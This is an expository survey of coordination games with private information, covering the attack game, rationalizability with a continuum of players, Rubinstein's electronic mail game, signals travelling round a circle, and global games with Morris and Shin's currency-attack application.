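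The example satisfies both conditions. A better signal raises b and also leads a player to expect that others have received better signals. Players with a bad signal expect 10% of the population to have a good one, those with a middling signal expect 33%, and those with a good signal expect 72%. Other equilibria may exist in which players attack on worse news but not on better, but they must lie between the two monotone extremes.

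"Always attack" and "never attack" are trivially monotone, since the action never falls as the signal improves. Van Zandt and Vives also show that the extreme equilibria rise or stay the same when every player's beliefs become more favourable. In the basic attack game, they remain "always attack" and "never attack" whatever the beliefs.

As Vives and Vravosinos point out, none of this requires a common prior. But Van Zandt and Vives need an order on signals, and in some situations there is no natural one. One depositor may be sure that a bank is sound but think most others have heard alarming rumours. Another may doubt the bank but think everyone else trusts it. It isn't obvious which of them has the better news.

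### Beliefs in a large population

Balbus and colleagues don't require signals to be ordered, and they allow a continuum of players. They describe information by a type space, a set of possible "states of the world". Each state determines whether conditions are favourable and what share of the population holds each belief. Each belief is itself a probability distribution over these states.

The three-signal example has only two states of the world. In the favourable one, 20% of players have b = 1/3 and 80% have b = 8/9. In the unfavourable one, half have b = 0, 40% have b = 1/3 and 10% have b = 8/9. These proportions also determine the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. For example, a player with b = 1/3 thinks there is a two-thirds chance that half the population is certain of the unfavourable state.

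A type space can also describe players who disagree without a common prior, or who agree about the state but not about what others think of it. Balbus and colleagues construct a type space that includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs (a player's beliefs about the state, about others' beliefs, and so on without end), so their results don't depend on a particular way of generating signals.

### What could rational players do?

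In an equilibrium, players correctly foresee each other's strategies. Interim correlated rationalizability requires only that players are rational, are certain that the others are rational, are certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. "Interim" means that the analysis starts after players have received their information.

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) introduced the concept of that name for games with finitely many players. Every action is initially available at every belief. The first round deletes an action at a given belief if it is not a best reply to any forecast of the others' actions that fits that belief. Each later round applies the same test but allows only forecasts in which the others take actions that remain. An action that survives every round at a given belief is rationalizable at that belief.

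"Correlated" means that a player may forecast that other players' actions depend on the state, even if those players don't observe it. Dekel and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states and two players. The first player can take a safe payoff of 3/5 or bet that the second player's action will match the state, which pays 1 if it does and nothing otherwise. A rational player rejects the bet if the second player's action must be independent of the state, because the bet then succeeds half the time. If the forecast may link the action to the state, the first player can believe the bet will always succeed.

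Without such links, the answer can depend on signals that give neither player any information about the state. Dekel and colleagues add a pair of signals that leave both players' beliefs at one half but reveal something about the state when combined. If the second player acts on one signal, the first player can expect to win the bet two thirds of the time, which is enough to accept it. Allowing correlation from the start removes this dependence, so only the hierarchy of beliefs about the state matters. In the attack game, allowing correlation changes nothing because the gain depends only on b and the expected value of f.

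Balbus and colleagues adapt the deletion procedure to a continuum of players. A theory of behaviour is a rule that lists the possible actions at each belief. It rationalizes itself if the listed actions are exactly those that a rational player might choose when certain that everyone else follows the theory. Their Theorem 1 shows that the actions left after all rounds of deletion form the largest theory that rationalizes itself.

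In the attack game, the largest theory that rationalizes itself is "anyone may do anything", since expecting everyone to attack justifies attacking and expecting nobody to attack justifies staying out. "Nobody attacks" also rationalizes itself. "Everyone attacks" rationalizes itself only if no player can be certain that the state is unfavourable. A player who was certain would be equally willing to stay out, which "everyone attacks" rules out. Everyone attacking is still an equilibrium in that case, because an equilibrium requires only that no player can do better by switching.

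The two descriptions don't always agree in infinite games. An action might survive every round because a different forecast justifies it each time, even though no single forecast justifies it at the end. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Infinite Games*, rule this out for finitely many players when payoffs are continuous and the set of actions is compact (roughly, bounded and including its boundary). Balbus and colleagues use a similar argument. They take the forecasts that justify an action in successive rounds and use compactness to find a subsequence that approaches a limit. The limit gives no weight to actions deleted in any round, and by continuity the original action is still a best reply to it.

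### Why the limits are themselves equilibria

Theorem 2 of Balbus and colleagues covers games with strategic complementarity and payoffs supermodular in a player's own action. In these games, the highest rationalizable actions at each belief together form an equilibrium, and so do the lowest. Every other equilibrium lies between these two.

The proof starts from "all attack" and deletes actions in rounds. After any round, a player can expect no more attacking than if everyone takes their highest remaining action. Under strategic complementarity, this expectation gives the player the strongest incentive to attack, so attacking survives the next round exactly when it is a best reply to everyone taking their highest remaining action. The highest remaining actions therefore never rise from one round to the next, and they approach a limit.

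This limit is an equilibrium. If attacking survives every round for a player, then by Theorem 1 some forecast involving only surviving actions justifies it. Attacking is at least as attractive when the player expects everyone to take their highest surviving action, so it remains a best reply. If attacking doesn't survive for a player, it isn't a best reply to this forecast, since otherwise it would have survived. The same argument in reverse applies to the lowest actions.

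Most of the technical difficulty comes from measurability. To compare the two actions, players need to know f, the size of the set of players who attack. With infinitely many possible beliefs, some sets of beliefs are too irregular to have a size. If players attacked exactly when their beliefs were in such a set, f might not exist.

This also prevents a direct use of Tarski's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that these games have equilibria. The theorem needs a complete lattice, but f may be undefined for the join of uncountably many measurable strategies. Milgrom and Roberts describe function spaces that are complete lattices if functions that differ only on a set of probability zero are treated as the same. But that requires a single probability distribution to determine which sets have probability zero, and Balbus and colleagues want an action for every possible belief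 without assuming a common prior. They instead delete actions in a sequence of rounds. They show that the highest actions left after each round form a measurable strategy, and the limit of a sequence of measurable strategies is also measurable.

This is the first existence result for Bayesian equilibria in games with a continuum of both players and states of nature. For the basic attack game, the belief-by-belief argument had already shown that equilibria exist. By Theorem 2, the same bounds also hold for all rationalizable behaviour, including in versions of the game where the extreme equilibria are harder to find.

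### When do the extremes coincide?

Theorem 2 implies that equilibrium is unique exactly when the greatest and least equilibria coincide, or equivalently when every belief leaves only one rationalizable action. These two equilibria never coincide in the basic attack game. Both actions are rationalizable at every belief, so even complete certainty about everyone's rationality rules out neither action. Models with a unique equilibrium typically include dominance regions, where one action is better whatever the others do.

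With the cost c raised to 0.6, the three-signal example shows how information can make the two extreme equilibria coincide. Players with a bad or middling signal now lose by attacking even if everyone else attacks, so they drop out in the first round. Players with a good signal then expect to lose about 0.01 by attacking, so they drop out in the second, and "never attack" is the only equilibrium. If nobody received a signal, every player would have b = 1/2 and would gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by joining a universal attack, so universal attack would still be an equilibrium. The players' information removes it, even though no signal makes attacking the better choice regardless of what the others do.

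All three signals end with the same action, but merging the players who receive them would bring back universal attack. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, find the same effect in a version of the electronic mail game with finitely many players and a common prior. Each deletion in that game depends on an earlier one, and treating players with the same final set of actions as identical breaks this chain. They show that in games with two actions, recording which actions survive each round is enough. In the basic attack game, every such record is the same because no round deletes anything.

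### What lies between them?

If players with the same signal take the same action, the three-signal example without the cost has exactly three equilibria: "never attack", "attack only on a good signal" and "always attack". The expected payoff is 0.5 in the first and last but 0.475 in the middle one, so the players would do slightly better to ignore their signals. In the middle equilibrium, most players take the right action in each state, but those who don't lower the payoffs of everyone who does.

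Equilibria cannot always be ranked from lowest to highest. Suppose π is 0.9 and players see a colour that has nothing to do with the state. Half the time 90% of them see red and the rest see blue, and half the time the proportions are reversed. A player who sees red expects 82% of the others to see red too, which is above the tipping fraction of 0.7. So "attack on red" is an equilibrium, and so is "attack on blue", but neither is higher than the other. Their join is "always attack" and their meet is "never attack".

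Best replies in one direction lead from the join or meet of two equilibria to an equilibrium, even when the join or meet is not one itself. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, proves this for finitely many players who have two actions and are never indifferent between them. To find the highest equilibrium below both, one starts with the players who attack in both (the meet) and lets anyone who now prefers the safe option switch to it. To find the lowest equilibrium above both, one starts with everyone who attacks in either (the join) and lets anyone else who now prefers to attack do so.

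In Neary's example, five players stand in a line, each in contact with their neighbours, and a sixth is in contact only with the middle player. Each attacks if more than 60% of their contacts do. There are four equilibria: everyone attacks, nobody attacks, or the middle and sixth players attack with the two players on either the left or the right of the line. The last two equilibria have only the middle and sixth players in common. If just these two attack, only one of the middle player's three contacts is attacking, so the middle player stops, and then the sixth does too. The highest equilibrium below both is therefore the one in which nobody attacks.

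Neary also shows how to find the range of equilibria that players can reach from any starting point by revising their choices one at a time. They reach the lowest equilibrium if players first leave until nobody else wants to, and then players join. They reach the highest if the joining comes first. As players revise their choices, the range can shrink but never grow.

Suppose that in the network the middle player, both players on the right and the nearer player on the left begin by attacking. If the far-left player reconsiders first, that player joins the attack, and universal attack becomes the only possible outcome. If the nearer player on the left reconsiders first, that player stops attacking, and universal attack is no longer possible, though the group may still end with nobody attacking or with the right-hand equilibrium. In the attack game without signals, the order in which players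 reconsider makes no difference, because everyone responds to the same f.

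## Can a signal that spreads through the population make it attack only when conditions are favourable?

In the three-signal example, players received their signals independently, and "attack only on a good signal" was an equilibrium because a player with a good signal expected 72% of the others to have one too. If a single signal passes from player to player instead, the first player in line to attack expects fewer than half of the others to join, which is too few when L exceeds M. Balbus and colleagues prove that if players who have heard nothing stay out, everyone else does too, however reliable the signal is.

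### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's game has the payoffs of the two-player attack game, so the share of others who attack is either 0 or 1. Only player 1 learns the state. If the state is favourable, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and then chooses an action.

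Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves that if player 1 stays out in the unfavourable state, then neither player ever attacks. The proof starts with a player 2 who has received nothing. Either the state is unfavourable, and attacking is worse than the safe option by M + L, or the first message got lost, and attacking is better by at most M. Player 2 therefore stays out if

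(1 − π)(M + L) > πεM.

Rubinstein assumes that π is below one half, which guarantees this. The assumption is stronger than necessary when few messages get lost. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the inequality holds for any π up to about 0.97.

Now take a player 1 who has sent one message and received no reply. The message got lost with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The second probability is smaller because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. Given the silence, the chance that player 1's own message got lost is therefore

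ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is always more than one half. In that case player 2 has heard nothing and stays out. With ε = 0.1, the chance is 0.526, so attacking yields at most 0.474 × 1 − 0.526 × 2 = −0.58, and player 1 stays out too.

A player 2 who has sent one message and heard nothing back is in the same position. That message probably got lost, in which case player 1 has one unanswered message and won't attack. The same reasoning applies to every number of messages. The players would attack if the odds were good, but at each step they are slightly worse than even.

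Each step requires L to exceed (1 − ε)M. If L is smaller, player 1 is willing to attack after a single unanswered message, provided player 2 attacks on receiving it.

If no message could get lost, both players would learn the state and could attack together whenever it was favourable. But if each message has a chance ε of one in a million of getting lost, the players never attack, even though their computers exchange a million messages on average. Liang says that whether this is surprising depends on how natural one finds this way of relaxing common knowledge. At ε = 0, only two situations can arise, and both players can tell them apart. Any ε above zero makes infinitely many situations possible, and a player who has sent a message is always unsure which of two has occurred.

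### A signal on a circle

Balbus and colleagues place the continuum of players on a circle of circumference 1, at positions from 0 up to 1. In the favourable state, a signal starts at position 0 and travels round the circle, taking one unit of time per lap, so it may pass the same player many times. In the unfavourable state, there is no signal. The signal stops at a random time, exponentially distributed with rate α, so it is still travelling at time x with probability e^(−αx) and lasts 1/α laps on average. With α = 0.1, it lasts ten laps on average and has about a 90% chance of completing the first.

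Players know their own position and how many times the signal has passed them. A player at position i whom it has never passed believes that the state is favourable with probability

b = π(1 − e^(−αi))/(1 − πe^(−αi)).

The player at position 0 always learns the state, so b is zero there. Silence is weaker evidence further round the circle, because the signal has had more time to die. With π = 1/2 and α = 0.1, b rises to about 8.7% just before the end of the first lap.

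Any player whom the signal has passed is certain that the state is favourable. If it has passed a player at position i exactly n times, it stopped between times n − 1 + i and n + i. (The paper misprints this interval as ni to ni + 1.) As in the mail game, the signal does not return, and the player does not know how far it got before it stopped.

### Why the signal does not lead to an attack

Balbus and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that there is only one equilibrium in which everyone who has heard nothing takes the safe option, and in it nobody attacks.

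Suppose there were another equilibrium. Each player who has heard the signal has a label, the time it last passed them. Let t be the earliest label at which players attack. A player with label t knows that the signal died less than one lap later, at time t + x for some x between 0 and 1. In that interval it passed a fraction x of the population. Everyone else has an earlier label or has heard nothing, and does not attack. So at most a fraction x attacks.

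An exponential signal is always more likely to die in the next moment than in any particular later one. Given that it died within a lap, the average value of x is

r(α) = 1/α − 1/(e^α − 1),

which is always below one half. For example, r(0.1) = 0.492 and r(1) = 0.418.

In the favourable state, the payoff from attacking is Mf − L(1 − f), so the tipping fraction is L/(M + L), which is above one half when L exceeds M. The earliest attacker therefore does better by staying out, which contradicts the assumption that this player attacks. If there is no single earliest attacker, only attackers with labels arbitrarily close to t, the argument still works because a player very close to t expects a fraction barely above r(α). The printed proof has (1 − L)f in place of L(1 − f) in the payoff, but its tipping fraction is correct.

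With M = 1, L = 2 and α = 0.1, the earliest attacker's expected payoff would be 3 × 0.492 − 2 ≈ −0.525. A more reliable signal helps very little. As α approaches zero, the player's belief approaches one in which every f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is the belief behind the Laplacian action. The expected loss approaches the average of 0.5 calculated earlier for π = 1.

Suppose everyone whom the signal has reached plans to attack. Deleting actions in rounds shows that this plan fails. Players at positions below about 0.19 who have heard the signal exactly once expect fewer than two thirds of the population to attack, so they don't attack. Players in the next 0.19 of a lap then drop out too, and each further round moves the boundary by the same distance. The boundary takes about five rounds to cover a lap, and the process never ends.

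The players would do much better if they could commit to attacking whenever the signal reached them. Each would get about 0.90 on average in the favourable state and 1 in the unfavourable one. At π = 1/2, the expected payoff would be about 0.95, compared with 0.5 if nobody ever attacks.

"Always attack" is still an equilibrium. Proposition 1 does not apply to it because players who have heard nothing also attack. It gives the same expected payoff of 0.5, since those players ignore what they could infer from hearing nothing.

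### When the loss is small

Balbus and colleagues consider only cases where L exceeds M. Extending their calculation shows that "attack if the signal has reached you at least once" can be an equilibrium when the loss is smaller.

The player at position 0 who has heard the signal once is the most doubtful of those who are supposed to attack. This player expects a fraction r(α) to attack. Players further along know that the signal has also reached everyone before them, and anyone who has heard it twice knows that it has reached the whole population. They are all willing to attack if the player at position 0 is, which requires

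L/(M + L) ≤ r(α).

Players who have heard nothing must also prefer the safe option. The most tempted of them is just short of position 1 and has the highest b. If the state is favourable after all, this player expects a fraction r(α) to attack, so the expected gain from attacking is

bM − (M + L)(1 − b × r(α)).

This is always negative when π is at most one half.

With M = 3, L = 1, α = 0.1 and π = 1/2, the tipping fraction in the favourable state is 0.25, well below 0.492. The player at position 0 gains 4 × 0.492 − 1 = 0.97 by attacking after one pass, while the most tempted player without a signal would lose about 3.57 by attacking. With the other numbers unchanged, the equilibrium holds until π reaches about 0.98. Above that, players near the end of the circle would attack even after hearing nothing.

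In this equilibrium a player's expected payoff is about 2.90, almost as much as the 3 that everyone would get if the state were public. "Always attack" and "never attack" each give an expected payoff of 1.5.

The table shows how large the loss can be for signals of different reliability, when M = 1 and π is at most one half.

| α | Average number of laps | Chance of completing the first lap | r(α) | Largest L for the threshold equilibrium |
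|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.499 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 0.492 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.418 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5% | 0.281 | 0.391 |

Even a poor signal can support the equilibrium if a failed attack costs little.

Players usually cannot agree to wait for stronger confirmation, such as a second pass of the signal. Suppose they attack only if the signal last passed them at or after some later time k. A player it last passed just before k also expects a fraction of about r(α) to attack. If L/(M + L) is below r(α), this player wants to attack too, then so does the player just before, and the cutoff moves back to the start of the first lap. It stops there because the next players have heard nothing and are much more pessimistic. If L/(M + L) is above r(α), the cutoff moves forward without end. A later cutoff is an equilibrium only if L/(M + L) equals r(α), so that the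 marginal player is indifferent.

### Shorter exchanges and shared defeats

Rubinstein noted that one way to allow his players to attack is to cap the number of messages. The player who sends the last permitted message does not expect a reply, so silence does not suggest that the message was lost. If the cap is one message, player 1 assigns probability 1 − ε to its arrival and is willing to attack if ε is at most M/(M + L), which is one third when M = 1 and L = 2.

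A higher cap makes a joint attack less likely, because the players attack together only if every permitted message arrives. With ε = 0.1, that happens 90% of the time with one message and 35% of the time with ten. The players also disagree about the best cap. In the favourable state, player 1's expected payoff is 0.7 with a cap of one and 0.81 with a cap of two, while player 2's is 0.9 and 0.63. Each prefers to receive the last message, because its sender may attack alone.

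The same remedy works on the circle if any signal that survives a full lap then stops. With α = 0.1, the player at position 0 now expects 95% of the population to hear the signal, because most signals complete the lap. With M = 1 and L = 2, "attack if the signal reached you" becomes an equilibrium because players no longer expect the signal to come back, even though it is no more reliable than before. At π = 1/2, each player gets an expected payoff of 0.95, which they could not get before.

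The other change is that a failed attack hurts both players. If player 1 attacks alone in the favourable state, player 2 also loses L, so each has more reason to join an attack that may be under way. A player who has sent one unanswered message then prefers to attack if ε is below M/(M + L), the same limit as for a cap of one message.

In a large crowd, this remedy fails if everyone shares a defeat, because one player's decision to stay out does not cause the defeat. It works if players meet in random pairs, because each player's loss then depends on their own choice. The tipping fraction in the favourable state then falls to L/(M + 2L). With M = 1 and L = 2, this fraction is 0.4, and the threshold equilibrium exists for α up to about 1.2.

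Players can also coordinate when their messages have different error rates, according to a result by Nicola Dimitri that De Jaegher (2015) reports in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*. Suppose player 1's messages fail 1% of the time and player 2's fail 10% of the time. After one unanswered message, player 1 thinks the reply is about ten times as likely to have been lost as the message, and so is willing to attack.

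Proposition 1 similarly depends on the signal being equally likely to die anywhere on the circle. If it could die only in the last tenth of a lap, the player at position 0 would know that at least 90% of the population had heard it. The threshold equilibrium could then exist when L is twice M.

### More players and more paths

Several authors have studied the mail game with more than two players but not a continuum. *Communication Networks in the N-Player Electronic Mail Game* (de Jaegher, 2007) considers, among other networks, a ring of players who pass a message around and must all attack for the attack to succeed. Since the message can take only one path, Rubinstein's result carries over. If the exchange has a deadline, the players attack only when they have received every message they could. The uninformed players do best if the message stops at the last of them, while the informed player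 wants it to come all the way back.

Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all together.

The result can fail when news reaches players by several paths. In De Jaegher's later paper, each player can hear from nature directly and forward every message to all the others until a deadline. Suppose there are three players, each message arrives with probability 0.7, M = 1 and L = 2, and an attack fails unless all three join. A player is willing to attack if the chance that both others will attack is at least two thirds.

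If nobody can forward the news, a player who hears it thinks there is only a 49% chance that both others heard it, so nobody attacks. If everyone who hears the news can pass it on once, "attack after any message" is an equilibrium. Even a player who heard the news directly and then received nothing from the others thinks there is a 78% chance that both will attack. In the favourable state, all three attack 84% of the time.

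De Jaegher proves more generally that longer communication can create an equilibrium with collective action where none existed, or make collective action more likely. Extra rounds require more messages to arrive along any one path, but they also add paths, and the second effect can be larger. This happens only if players are willing to attack after receiving a few of the available confirmations. If every player waits for all the confirmations, extra rounds make an attack less likely, as in the two-player game.

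The deadline matters here too. In the 2007 paper, where a player's decision depends on particular confirmations, the players never attack if the exchange has no final round, even though messages can travel by many paths. For any message that is supposed to be enough to trigger an attack, someone could still have received a confirmation of it and did not.

Liang has an exercise in which a relay makes coordination easier. Two spies each check whether the coast is clear and report to a server, which replies to both only if it has heard from both. They confirm, the server replies again, and so on. Suppose a spy has received the server's first reply but not its second. If errors are rare, four causes are about equally likely:

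- The other spy never received the first reply.
- The spy's own confirmation got lost.
- The other spy's confirmation got lost.
- The server's second reply to this spy got lost.

The other spy knows less only in the first case. The spy can therefore expect the other to attack with a probability of about three quarters, compared with just under one half in the mail game. Attacking after the first reply is then worthwhile if L is below about 3M. With M = 1 and L = 2, the spies can coordinate, although the players in Rubinstein's game could not.

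Correlated message losses can also help players coordinate. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, show that if messages to different players tend to arrive or fail together, there can be equilibria in which players act after a minimum number of confirmations. The correlation lets players infer something about which message failed when a reply is missing. But correlation is not enough by itself. Losses on the circle are correlated, since a signal that dies reaches no one further along, yet Proposition 1 still holds.

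In all these models except some that Morris considers, computers send the messages automatically. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) make communication voluntary and costly. They find several equilibria, including one in which players ignore messages and another in which player 1 sends a single message and both act on it if it arrives.

*Efficient communication in the electronic mail game* (De Jaegher, 2008) argues that long chains of confirmations depend on a rule that lets players send a message only in reply to the previous one. Without that rule, equilibria that require confirmations of confirmations fail standard tests of stability. The mail game is therefore better evidence about automatic exchanges with no fixed end than about communication between people who can choose when to stop.

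### Unsure when, but not whether

Players can coordinate more easily if they are sure that a message will arrive but do not know exactly when. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) study attacks by two generals who may start at different times, as long as each starts before a deadline. Both get 1 if the attack succeeds and suffer a loss if it fails.

In the simplest example, the first general must start by period 49 and the second by period 99. Only the first learns whether conditions are good. A message to the second general takes 50 or 51 periods, and the second general's clock may be off by one period. In the best equilibrium, the first general sends the news at once and attacks if it is good, and the second attacks when the good news arrives. The attack succeeds whenever conditions are good, even though the second general has learned nothing about conditions when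 the first has to commit.

As with the undated message discussed earlier, the news never becomes common knowledge in the usual sense because the players don't all learn it at the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition tied to events instead of moments. Under this definition, the first general knows when sending the message that the second will know, when receiving it, what the first knew when sending it, and so on without end. If knowledge does not change over time, this is the same as the usual definition.

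They then prove that if the loss from a failed attack is infinite, the generals can do no better than to attack as soon as it is common knowledge, in this sense, that conditions are good and that both can start in time. This holds for any pattern of delays. In another of their examples, the message to the second general takes from 1 to 100 periods, each equally likely. The first general must now wait for a confirmation before attacking, and the two attack about 46% of the time when conditions are good.

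The generals are very cautious because the loss from a failed attack is infinite. If the first general attacked immediately and the second attacked whenever the message arrived, they would fail only when the delay was 100 periods, which happens 1% of the time. Both would be better off doing this if the loss from a failure were less than about 52 times the gain from a success.

Gonczarowski and Moses acknowledge that their definition does not help when a message may never arrive, as in the mail game. On the circle, the chance that the signal dies prevents players from attacking only in the favourable state. If the signal travelled at an unknown speed but never died, they could do so, as long as they chose after the slowest possible signal had completed a lap.

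### How fragile is universal attack?

When L exceeds M, the only simple alternative to "never attack" on the circle is "always attack", which depends on the tie between the two actions in the unfavourable state. Suppose again that each attacker loses an additional c in that state. Balbus and colleagues do not include this cost, so the results below extend their model.

As before, universal attack is then an equilibrium only if every player's belief b is at least c/(M + c). For players who have heard nothing, b is always below

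π(1 − e^(−α))/(1 − πe^(−α)).

If players who have not heard the signal assign a probability below c/(M + c) to the state being favourable, none of them attacks, even if they expect everyone else to. Proposition 1 then applies, because players who have heard the signal know that the state is favourable and can ignore c. When L exceeds M, nobody attacks.

Take M = 1, L = 2, c = 0.1, π = 1/2 and α = 0.1. Without signals, each player would gain 0.45 by joining a universal attack. With signals, b is at most 0.087, just below the required 0.091, so "never attack" is the only equilibrium.

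A much smaller cost is usually enough, because players near position 0 are almost certain that the state is unfavourable when they hear nothing. Suppose that players who have heard nothing stay out if their position is below k. In the unfavourable state, a fraction k of the population is then missing, so a player at position k who has heard nothing loses c + (M + L)k by attacking. In the favourable state, the player gains at most M, and the chance that the signal died before reaching position k is at most αk. The player therefore stays out if

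παkM < (1 − π)(c + (M + L)k).

If παM is at most (1 − π)(M + L), this holds at every k for any positive c, so the boundary cannot settle anywhere on the circle, and everyone who has heard nothing eventually drops out. With M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1/2, this happens for any α up to 3.

With α = 0.1 and a cost of only 0.001, all players who have heard nothing drop out within three rounds of deletion. Those in the first 1% of the circle drop out in the first round, those up to 32% in the second, and the rest in the third. Players who have heard the signal then also drop out, by the argument behind Proposition 1.

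The cost has a better effect if the loss is small. With M = 3, L = 1, α = 0.1 and π = 1/2, it also stops players who have heard nothing from attacking, but those who have heard the signal still attack. The greatest equilibrium changes from "always attack" to "attack if the signal has reached you", which is close to the best the players could achieve. "Never attack" remains an equilibrium.

When L exceeds M, however, the players may be much better off without the signal. Suppose that π = 0.9, M = 1, L = 2, α = 0.1 and c = 0.001. Without a signal, universal attack is an equilibrium and gives each player about 0.9. With a signal that has a 90% chance of reaching everyone when conditions are favourable, the only equilibrium is "never attack", which gives each player 0.1.

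## When does private information leave only one equilibrium?

Private signals leave a single equilibrium under two conditions. First, some signals must be bad enough that a player would refrain from attacking, and others good enough that a player would attack, whatever the other players did. Second, private signals must be informative enough relative to what all players know in common. The basic attack game fails the first condition because a lone attacker loses L even in the favourable state.

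Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the standard model, the global game, in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Nature picks the payoffs at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. For two players with two actions each, Carlsson and van Damme showed that as the error shrinks to zero, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant action. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks in 1998, and their later survey sets out the version with a continuum of players.

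### Dominance regions

Their main example is again the investment game, where the gain from the risky action is θ + f − 1 and θ measures how favourable conditions are. The same analysis applies to attacking. The dominance regions are θ above 1, where even a lone attacker gains, and θ below 0, where an attacker loses even if everyone attacks. Between them, "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" would both be equilibria if the players knew θ.

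Instead, each player sees a signal x, which equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose for now that players consider every value of θ equally likely before seeing their signals. This prior is improper because its total probability is infinite, but players only need beliefs after seeing a signal, and those beliefs are proper distributions. A player with signal x believes that θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ. The player believes that any other player's signal is also normally distributed around x, but with the larger standard deviation σ√2, because that signal has its own error.

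### Deleting strategies from both ends

When σ = 0.1, in the first round of deletion, players with signals above 1 attack and players with signals below 0 stay out, whatever they expect the others to do.

For a player with a signal of 0.9, the worst case is that only players with signals above 1 attack. The player expects 24% of the others to have such signals, so the expected gain from attacking is at least 0.9 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.14. By the same argument, players attack at signals down to about 0.85, where they expect 15% of the others to attack. By symmetry, players with signals below 0.15 stay out. Each later round repeats the argument with the boundaries from the round before.

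| Round | Players stay out below | Players attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The upper and lower boundaries meet at 1/2. If the upper boundary stopped at k, a player with signal k would be indifferent when exactly the players with signals above k attack. This player thinks any other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, so expects half the population to attack. The expected gain from attacking is therefore k − 1/2, which is zero only at k = 1/2. The same argument applies to the lower boundary, so the only remaining strategy is to attack on signals above 1/2 and stay out on signals below it.

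Smaller errors make each step shorter, so deletion takes more rounds, but the boundaries still meet at 1/2. With σ = 0.01, a player with a signal of 0.6 is 40 standard deviations from the region where attacking is dominant, but still attacks because of a chain of reasoning that starts in that region.

In this equilibrium θ determines f. With σ = 0.1, 84% of the players attack if θ is 0.6 and 16% if it is 0.4. With σ = 0.01, almost everyone attacks if θ is 0.6 and almost nobody if it is 0.4. Play is again close to all-or-nothing, but θ now determines which extreme occurs. The players do not always reach the better extreme. A universal attack would give each of them θ, which is a gain whenever θ is above 0, yet almost nobody attacks when θ is 0.4.

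### Why every f is equally likely at the cutoff

If payoffs are linear, we only need to know that the player at the cutoff expects half the others to attack. Otherwise, we need the player's whole belief about f.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If everyone with a signal above x attacks, then

f = 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ).

The fraction f of players who attack is below z exactly when θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A player with signal x assigns probability z to that event, so the player considers every f between 0 and 1 equally likely. For example, the player thinks there is a 10% chance that fewer than 10% attack and a 50% chance that fewer than 50% do.

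The reason is that players with no prior idea of θ cannot tell whether their own error was high or low, so they learn nothing about their rank in the population from their signal. This is true for errors of any size and any continuous distribution. The belief behind the Laplacian action, introduced earlier as a rule for players who know nothing about each other, is the correct belief for the player at the cutoff. Other players have different beliefs. With σ = 0.1, for example, a player with a signal of 0.7 expects 92% to attack. The Laplacian action is still right for these players because the gain rises with θ.

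Morris and Shin apply this to currency attacks. A devaluation occurs if a critical share of speculators sell the currency, and this share is larger when the economy is stronger. Suppose that selling costs 2 and that a devaluation is worth 10 before this cost. A speculator then needs at least a 20% chance of success to attack. If every f is equally likely, the chance is at least 20% when the critical share is at most 80%. With very small errors, speculators therefore attack whenever fewer than 80% of them are needed. Larger reserves raise the critical share, and so deter some attacks by changing what speculators expect of each other.

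A single equilibrium also lets us work out the effects of changing payoffs, which can be surprising. In Morris and Shin's model of debt, lenders who refuse to renew a loan receive its collateral, and the borrower's project fails if too many refuse. In one example, a loan that promises 1 is worth 0.50 in advance without collateral but only 0.22 with collateral worth 0.2. Collateral makes lenders more willing to refuse renewal, so the project fails in more states.

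### What the result assumes

For a flat prior, Morris and Shin prove that only one strategy survives deletion under five assumptions:

- The gain from attacking never falls as f rises.
- The gain never falls as conditions improve.
- A player who considers every f equally likely is indifferent in exactly one state.
- There is a dominance region at each end.
- The expected gain varies continuously with the signal and with the player's belief about f.

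With any other smooth prior that gives every θ some weight, the same cutoff holds approximately once the errors are small enough. This requires slightly stronger versions of the assumptions.

The first assumption can be weakened. In a bank run, once withdrawals have exhausted the bank's cash, withdrawing becomes less attractive relative to waiting as f rises, because more people share the same cash. If the gain changes sign only once as f rises, and higher signals are always better evidence of higher states, there is still exactly one symmetric equilibrium with a cutoff. Other kinds of equilibria might exist, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner rule them out in their model of bank runs only for uniformly distributed errors.

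The basic attack game has no dominance region for attacking. When the game is written in the same form, θ stays below 1 however good a player's signal is, so deletion cannot start at the upper end and "never attack" survives. Deletion cannot start at the lower end either, because the two actions tie in the unfavourable state, so "always attack" also survives.

A small cost c of attacking in the unfavourable state breaks the tie, so deletion can start from the lower end. This is why the cost had such a large effect on the circle.

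Adding a few states in which even a lone attacker wins, for example because the enemy has already fled, would rule out the equilibrium in which players never attack. But if L exceeds M and players observe conditions with very small errors, they would still stay out in the ordinary favourable state, because staying out is the Laplacian action there, meaning the best response for a player who considers every proportion of attackers equally likely.

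### What happens when players share information?

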